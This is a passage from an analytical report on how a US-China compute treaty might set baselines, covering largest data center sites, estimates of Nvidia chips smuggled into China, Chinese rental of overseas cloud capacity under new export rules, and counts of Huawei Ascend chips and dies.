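DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site is in Ulanqab and could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan.

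For the building due to open at Horinger in 2028, Epoch AI counts about 76,000 chips of this type as 37,000 H100e, or a little under half an H100 each. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips equal about 78,000 H100e, which is slightly less than Horinger has now and about 2% of the record projected for January 2028. They would use less than 300 MW of a site planned for about 1 GW, so DeepSeek would have room for several times as many chips.

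Filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that a shortage of advanced memory could limit 950DT production in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands of chips, which Huawei must divide among many customers.

DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count such a site as a training site. If they went by declared use, they would leave it out, but inspectors would have to keep checking that DeepSeek hadn't started training there. If they went by what the chips and network could do, they would probably include it, even though DeepSeek has tried training on Huawei chips before and still relies on Nvidia's.

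The same problem affects American sites. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so its full capacity may never go into a single training run.

### Missing sites and linked campuses

These comparisons could be missing a large Chinese site. Epoch AI estimates that its data center list covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. For *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with a combined capacity of 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. They found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

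One candidate is a 1 GW data center that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished and partly switched on, using only Chinese chips (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a full gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100e, four times as much as Ulanqab. This would take roughly 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than two-thirds of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Most of the site is therefore probably still empty, unless Z.ai has found a large supply of other Chinese chips.

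Chip sales also limit how wrong the overall picture can be. If Huawei's customers had put all 907,000 of those chips at one site, it would have had about 690,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's current total. A hidden Chinese site as large as Colossus 2 would need a large number of smuggled Nvidia chips or a much larger supply of Chinese chips than researchers have found.

Linked campuses are a bigger problem for the definition. Google has four sites in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa. In mid-2026 the largest had about 160,000 H100e, and the four together had about 510,000. There is no public evidence that Google trains one model across all four, although a SemiAnalysis text in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* singles out Google for its skill at training across data centers. Epoch AI considers such training uncommon so far and says developers have demonstrated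 it only at scales smaller than the largest clusters.

Even the boundary of an ordinary campus can be disputed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the older Memphis site separately, with 276,000 H100e, though it shares an owner and a city with Colossus 2. If negotiators combined the two, the largest American site would rise from 1.48 million to 1.75 million H100e. SpaceXAI is also extending Colossus 2 to two more sites across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). If a treaty used a distance rule, companies would have an incentive to build just beyond the limit and connect the buildings by fiber.

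### What a largest-site baseline would record

A baseline set at the capacity of each country's largest site would roughly measure the largest training run the country could do on one campus. With chips running at half their peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, and the Ulanqab campus about 10²⁷. Even the Chinese figure is about a thousand times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Inspectors could also check this baseline more easily than a national inventory, because they could concentrate on a few sites that are visible from space.

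On this measure the United States leads by about 12 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of chips by country. But a single site is a poor guide to the rest of the country. A baseline that recorded only Colossus 2 would omit Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest American site, which has 769,000 H100e, six times as much as Ulanqab. If the world's stock has kept growing 2.5-fold a year and 72% of it is in the United States, Colossus 2 holds less than 5% of American computing power. Ulanqab holds about 5% of the official Chinese total for September 2026. Both countries could therefore multiply their stocks by building more sites of the same size, without enlarging their biggest one.

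## Counting smuggled chips

In these estimates, a smuggled chip is one that US rules bar from China but that someone has physically moved there anyway. An H20 that reached Shanghai in March 2025 was a legal import, but one that arrived without a license that May was smuggled. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the newer US licenses, and those are legal imports too. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore are a third category. Renting them is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

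It can be hard to tell which category a chip belongs in. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips and couldn't locate the other 50,000, which had more computing power than Huawei's whole campus at Horinger. The missing chips would count as idle foreign capacity if they were in a Southeast Asian warehouse, but as smuggled if they were in China. Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many it found there.

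Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. His statement confirms the smuggling but does not indicate how large it is.

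In his opening statement, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed both smuggling and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A baseline that counted chips by territory would include smuggled chips in China's total, but not chips accessed remotely from China.

### Scaling up from known cases

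Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far, gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). It combines the results of two models that estimate the same quantity. The diversion model starts with chips that reportedly left the legitimate supply chain, and the resale model starts with chips on sale in China.

For the diversion model, they collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The second number is larger because many of the chips are Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total:

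- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips or 141,000 H100e.
- Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would come to about 111,000 H100e.

The next largest case involves 10,000 H100s.

Neither of the two big cases is certain. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers in China, though they also write that most of the servers went there. The size of the order supports that claim, since Grunewald points out that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 MW of data-center capacity to run them, and Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports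 of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall.

The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = reported compute that really reached China ÷ detection rate

A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves 153,000. The table shows this figure and, for comparison, the full 282,000, each divided by several detection rates.

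| Share of smuggling detected | Estimate from 153,000 H100e | Estimate from 282,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 | 353,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 470,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |

The middle column is close to the results of the full diversion model, which has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. So uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly the whole width of that interval.

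There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. The 90% interval for the rate is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. In the simplified version of the calculation, using 60% instead of 80% raises the low end of the smuggling estimate from 191,000 to 255,000 H100e.

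Scaling up also magnifies any mistake about a big case. If Nvidia is right that it has found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, removing them from the simplified calculation lowers the 25% estimate by about 178,000 H100e. Other reporting since April 2026 could raise the estimate. Grunewald cites an article in The Information that describes shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, based on two people who know a former Megaspeed executive. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases. If the mix of models were the same as in the Supermicro case, they would amount to roughly 420,000 H100e, but it's unclear when they arrived or how many of them are already included in Epoch AI's cases.

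Public documents that name specific chips capture very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. That is around half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It believes both findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

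### Multiplying dealers by sales

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had already built such a model for 2024, and they explain its inputs in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and its reporters could verify 25 of them. The CNAS researchers found a similar total in their own searches and assumed that the true number could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. They also assumed that the average dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year.

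Both ranges are wide, so a reasonable midpoint is the geometric mean, which differs from the low and high ends by the same factor. That gives about 75 dealers selling about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year.

The sales figure is the weaker of the two. CNAS's own tally of news reports suggests an average of only about 200 chips per dealer per year, the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips, an eighth as many. The researchers assumed higher sales because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice. That seems reasonable, but it makes the typical result depend on a few large orders that may be unrepresentative.

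Epoch AI kept this structure and made three changes:

1. It widened the number of dealers for 2025 to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year.
2. It allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the H20 was under a US ban. The Financial Times had reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips over those months, nearly $400 million of it through one seller.
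3. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and scaled the result up to include the rest.

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The researchers combined the models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average. They gave the diversion model more weight because court documents contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's median. Both models allow for some extremely high values, and such a value raises an average more than an equally unlikely low value lowers it.

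Averaging the two models also narrows the interval. Their low ends are 180,000 and 230,000 H100e, but the blend's is 290,000 because both models seldom produce a very low value in the same draw. This narrowing is justified only if the models' errors are independent, but the errors are partly shared. Five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the Supermicro case. The interval should therefore probably be wider, with a low end nearer 200,000. Epoch AI is nevertheless almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, which is more confidence than either model alone would support.

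### Why the three estimates agree

The estimates by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have overlapping intervals and medians of the same order:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 | Uses CNAS's figure | 169,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
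| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval, both years | No estimate | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

This agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS and used it as the starting point for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for dealers, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI then added the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. If the average dealer sells 200 chips a year, all three estimates are too high for the same reason. The diversion model is the only large part of these estimates that doesn't come from CNAS, and it depends on an assumed detection rate.

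About half of the difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI totals comes from their estimates of how many chips were smuggled, and half from their assumptions about which models those chips were. Epoch AI assumes roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

For 2024, ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, although about a third of the chips in CNAS's model are older A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e, and using that number would reduce ChinaTalk's total for both years to about 415,000. ChinaTalk's smuggling interval, like its interval for China's whole stock, is probably too wide, because ChinaTalk adds the two years' low ends together to get the low end and their high ends together to get the high end.

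As a rough check outside its model, CNAS counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers may advertise the same servers.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on counts of dealers or known cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

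Such a gap can arise because China and Malaysia enforce different rules. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced US AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), so a lawful shipment after that date should have left a record.

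In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, Epoch AI's figures work out to about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 30% of Epoch AI's median. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, the number would be closer to 100,000.

The $3.2 billion gap can't be added to the 282,000 H100e in known cases, because some servers may be counted in both. Megaspeed's missing chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. Trade statistics also don't identify the chips, so part of the gap may be ordinary servers. But the gap makes a very low total harder to believe. If most of it is AI chips, one country accounts for well over half of the 290,000 H100e at the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

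### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which it first published in November (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The total excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, such as the H20. It comes from a commercial model that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, and outsiders can't check all its data.

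The conversion from 1.5 GW to H100e depends on the generation of chip. At the power use per H100e of Colossus, which has mainly older Nvidia chips, the total is about a million H100e. Colossus 2 has newer chips and needs only 0.85 kW per H100e, which would give almost 1.8 million H100e. That is only about 700,000 physical chips, because each is worth about 2.5 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the number at up to 1.5 million chips, or 1 kW each. That is plausible only if the 1.5 GW covers just the chips and not the servers around them.

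SemiAnalysis's total of 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e is higher than Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but it covers almost a year more. In December Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026, which would buy roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the 2025 prices above. Subtracting that from SemiAnalysis's total leaves about 300,000 to 1.2 million through the end of 2025, well within Epoch AI's interval. The subtraction is rough, because some of the $11 billion may not have been spent on AI chips and the statistics miss some routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

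Some of the public evidence cited for chip smuggling is weaker than suggested. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. The gap therefore also includes legal sales, such as an ordinary Taiwanese server that a Malaysian distributor sells to a Chinese bank.

The prices are stronger evidence. Servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia to China have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than a general-purpose server costs. The average jumped in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States.

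The difference in recording rules also affects the Malaysian check. If Chinese customs officers apply their rule consistently, they record a server built in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia as Taiwanese, and the $3.8 billion excludes it. The Malaysian gap would then exclude one of the flows that SemiAnalysis is trying to measure.

### What smuggling adds to China's stock

ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2025. The next table adds Epoch AI's low, middle and high figures.

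| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled H100e | All chips in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.65 million | 18% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 2.02 million | 33% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 2.96 million | 54% |

The low and high cases differ by 1.3 million H100e, almost as much as all the legal imports and Chinese-made chips together. If the United States had 15 million H100e at the time, its lead in chips on its own territory was about 9 to 1 in the low case, 7 to 1 in the middle case and 5 to 1 in the high case.

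China's official total of 1.6 million H100s for the same date would fit the low case, but only if officials counted smuggled chips.

Some of the smuggled chips may not be working. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of them, and it's unclear how well other engineers can repair the hardware. If the baseline counted only working chips, China's computing power might therefore be lower than the table shows.

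Nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's total reached China in 2025, so a baseline dated to the end of 2024 would include only about 159,000 H100e of smuggled chips.

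## Counting rented and overseas computing power

An inspector who found a smuggled chip in China would know to count it toward China. But Chinese companies also use many chips outside China, which they rent in Malaysia, Japan and elsewhere. China's baseline could be much larger if a treaty counted those chips as Chinese.

### Three rules for assigning a chip

A treaty could assign chips by territory, by ownership or by use. For ownership, what counts is where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and for use, the home country of the company whose work the chip runs. A Google chip in Iowa that runs Google's own models is American under all three rules, but they diverge for data centers like these:

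| Data center | By territory | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned site in Malaysia, leased to a Chinese company | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Chinese-owned site in Malaysia, used by its owner | Malaysia | China | China |
| Emirati-owned site in Abu Dhabi, leased to a US lab | UAE | UAE | United States |
| Chinese-owned site in the United States, used by its owner | United States | China | China |

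Suppose the first site has 36,000 Nvidia B200s, or about 90,000 H100e. Under a territorial rule, a US–China treaty wouldn't count them, because Malaysia isn't a party. Under an ownership rule, they would count toward the American limit, although a Chinese company does all the computing. Under a use rule, they would add more to China's total than Huawei's whole campus at Horinger does.

US export law makes it rare for Chinese companies to own advanced American chips overseas. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to ship such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. This helps explain why Chinese companies usually rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. They could still equip a foreign site with Huawei chips, which a territorial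 rule would also miss.

In the Gulf case, only a use rule credits the United States with its own lab's computing power. Epoch AI notes that the two leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all their compute from cloud companies. Ownership and use rules credit the same country when the cloud company is American, but different countries when an American lab leases from an Emirati owner.

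The last case is also possible. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A territorial rule would then count chips that a Chinese company owns and uses toward the American baseline.

A rule that counts chips by use needs a definition of the user, which is hard to write. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers, so a single chip can have an owner, a middleman and a tenant. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, using chips that could amount to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether those chips count as OpenAI's. Both companies are American, so the answer wouldn't affect a national total. But if a Singaporean cloud company ran a Chinese developer's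 model for customers in Indonesia, negotiators could argue for counting the chips toward any of the three countries.

### ByteDance and other known tenants

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears to be the largest Chinese user of computing power abroad. ChinaTalk names a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, run with the American cloud company Oracle, as the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese rentals. ByteDance is also working with Aolani Cloud on a Malaysian project with about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion. Aolani presumably owns the chips, despite that headline, because ByteDance would have needed a US license to buy them.

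Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) from a Japanese cloud provider. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers who describe this deal also found that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Because AI chips age quickly, a lease that long gives the customer nearly as much use of a chip as owning it would.

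Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to using this capacity for large-scale training than latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A ChinaTalk reader argued this in response to ChinaTalk, which sees latency as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can do such training. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asian data centers. During training, chips mainly exchange data with other chips at the same site, so the developer's distance from the site matters little. Latency would matter more if a developer tried to combine leased sites in several countries into one training run.

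Some leased sites could therefore count as Chinese training sites under a use rule. The Aolani project alone would be about three-quarters the size of the Ulanqab campus.

### How much China rents

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies could reach 1,026,000 H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria built the estimate from these inputs:

- Dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia, which contribute the most. They include the Oracle cluster in Johor and projects by Tencent and Alibaba.
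- Sites with confirmed chip counts, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech, which have narrower ranges.
- Capacity in American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports.
- A multiplier for access that nobody has discovered.

The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in the smuggling models, because known leases are poor evidence of how many others exist. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing smaller cloud companies for capacity, but didn't know how many of those companies had agreed.

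King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post for The Substrate, set a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting US chips. For the upper bound, King worked down from all the chips that could be for rent:

1. The leading chip companies sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 through the end of 2025.
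2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
3. Subtracting the capacity set aside for American frontier labs leaves about 11 million. King included lab sites that opened as late as May 2026, because owners need at least three to six months to test and commission new chips.
4. Sorting through the buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category brings the total to about 9 million.

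The upper bound measures the computing power that cloud companies could rent to anyone, including banks in New York and drug companies in Basel. King calls it outsized compared with the reported deals and thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

King's lower bound and ChinaTalk's median are fairly close. If the known leases in ChinaTalk's model also add up to about 670,000 H100e, a multiplier of only 1.5 would account for the difference. But both researchers relied on press reports, so the agreement adds little confidence. The true total could also be below 670,000, because ChinaTalk's range starts lower and a reported deal may include chips the provider hasn't yet installed. ByteDance and Aolani, for example, were still building their Malaysian project when the Wall Street Journal reported it.

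The next table shows how these estimates would change the American lead at the end of 2025. It starts with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e physically in China and 15 million for the United States. Each later row moves the rented chips from the American total to China's, assuming American companies own all of them.

| Rented capacity (million H100e) | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
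| None counted | 1.8 | 15.0 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.60 (ChinaTalk, low) | 2.4 | 14.4 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.67 (King, lower bound) | 2.5 | 14.3 | 6 to 1 |
| 1.03 (ChinaTalk, median) | 2.8 | 14.0 | 5 to 1 |
| 1.80 (ChinaTalk, high) | 3.6 | 13.2 | 4 to 1 |
| 9.00 (King, upper bound) | 10.8 | 6.0 | 0.6 to 1 |

With King's upper bound, China would be using almost twice as much computing power as the United States, which is not credible. Across ChinaTalk's range, the United States uses about four to six times as much as China.

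The American figures in the table are probably higher than a full count by use would give. They exclude only chips rented to Chinese customers, but American cloud companies also rent chips to European, Japanese and Indian customers. A full count by use would exclude those chips too, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

King's headline claim, that rentals could be raising China's computing power by over 60%, depends on a small starting figure. The increase of 670,000 H100e is 60% of about 1.1 million, which is close to Epoch AI's count of legally owned chips. It is 37% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts in China, which includes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers.

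The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* that the five largest American developers will be using roughly 10 times as much computing power as the five largest Chinese developers at the end of 2026. For the two countries as a whole, it projects a ratio of about 8 to 1. ByteDance's overseas rentals raise the Chinese figure. The two ratios imply that the top five developers use a larger share of the national total in the United States than in China. If the American five used 75% of their country's total, for example, the Chinese five would use 60% of theirs.

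The gap is much wider when measured by ownership. King cites a projection that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Rentals probably explain much of the difference between 20 to 1 and 8 to 1, though smuggled chips may explain some of it.

### Why the cloud companies' records are private

Cloud companies could replace most of this guesswork with a count. To bill customers, they have to know how many chips each one has reserved, of what type and for how long. If every provider added up the capacity it rents to customers with a Chinese parent company, the total would be close to the number that ChinaTalk and King tried to estimate.

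No general rule requires cloud providers to report their rentals to Chinese customers. The Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" regulation in January 2024 that would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but ChinaTalk's April 2026 article describes it as still unimplemented. King wrote in May that if providers track their Chinese rentals, they don't share the figure with the public or, as far as King knew, with the US government. Providers have commercial reasons to keep customer lists private, and ChinaTalk lists privacy rights and legal liability as obstacles to sharing the data.

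The US government receives some records of remote users. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule requires license applicants to list remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company (Federal Register, 2026), but it covers only chips that need such a license. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said the bill would give them the legal clarity to do so (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). But reporting would be voluntary and limited to suspected misuse, so it wouldn't produce a total for rented computing power.

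Even a provider's complete records may not identify who uses the computing power, because the customer paying the bill may be a reseller or a shell company. Chinese tenants have copies of the same contracts, so their government could compile a second list. Comparing the two lists would be useful under a proportional freeze based on use, because China would gain from overstating its rentals and the United States would gain from understating them.

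### The November 2026 rule and the Remote Access Security Act

US rules mostly did not restrict renting computing power until November 19, 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. The department's export-control bureau says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The Aolani project would exceed it more than a hundredfold. The rule adds together the computing power of data centers that are networked to work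 as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Threatening an operator's supply of new chips is less direct than ordering it to disconnect the tenant, but it may be enough. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. Spring estimates of rented capacity could therefore soon be too high.

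There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. The exception comes with conditions, according to iNews24's South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). It could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to count chips used this way, which a company might later switch to training.

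The Remote Access Security Act would put control over remote access into US export law. It had not become law by December 4, 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation. The bill remains relevant because the November rule is interim, and a later administration could withdraw it without congressional approval. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

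### Who gains from each rule

Under a proportional freeze, the ownership rule favors the United States most. It counts the chips American companies rent to foreigners as American and gives China its smallest baseline. But Chinese companies could still rent chips, so China could continue to use more computing power than its limit suggests. American negotiators might also find the rule awkward to defend, because their government now regulates chips according to who uses them.

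The territorial rule leaves overseas chips out of both baselines. This lowers China's baseline by about a million H100e of recorded capacity, but Chinese companies could keep using those chips and rent more without breaking the cap. American companies could expand abroad in the same way, and they have more money and easier access to Nvidia's chips. Malaysia and the Gulf states would probably gain the most, because both sides would have a reason to build there. A treaty could prevent this expansion only by including the host countries or by adding a second rule for overseas sites.

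Counting by use gives China its largest baseline, about 2.8 million H100e instead of 1.8 million on ChinaTalk's figures. But 36% of that capacity would depend on other governments. The United States can threaten the chip supply of any operator that rents to Chinese companies, even a Japanese one. The host country can intervene too. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of advanced chips, iNews24 reported, citing Reuters.

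How much the larger baseline helps China depends on what the treaty allows when a lease ends. If China's limit fell with each lost lease, the United States could lower it back to 1.8 million by refusing licenses. If China could replace rented chips with its own, it would keep the 2.8 million limit but might need years to reach it again. Replacing 1.03 million H100e would take about 1.35 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, roughly one and a half times as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

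The incentives reverse if both countries face the same cap. Counting rented chips would bring China closer to that cap, so Chinese negotiators would want to leave them out and American negotiators would want to include them.

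## Counting Chinese-made chips

Chinese-made chips that run in China don't raise the arguments that rented chips do, but they are hard to count because each one passes through several stages between the factory and the data center. Analysts count at different stages, sometimes without saying which.

### From dies to working chips

An AI chip starts as one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A packaging company joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside them, to make the finished chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B contains one die and the 910C contains two, so the number of dies can be almost twice the number of chips.

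*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and projects 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so those 805,000 chips would contain about 1.46 million dies (152,000 + 2 × 653,000). Chip and die counts also differ in Huawei's production plan for 2026, which RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports as 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models.

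A count of dies also depends on whether it includes defective ones. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an analyst's estimate that only about 30% of 910C production was usable. At that rate, a factory makes more than three dies for each one that works. Huawei's internal projections also include dies already in its inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A projection for one year can therefore include dies made in an earlier one.

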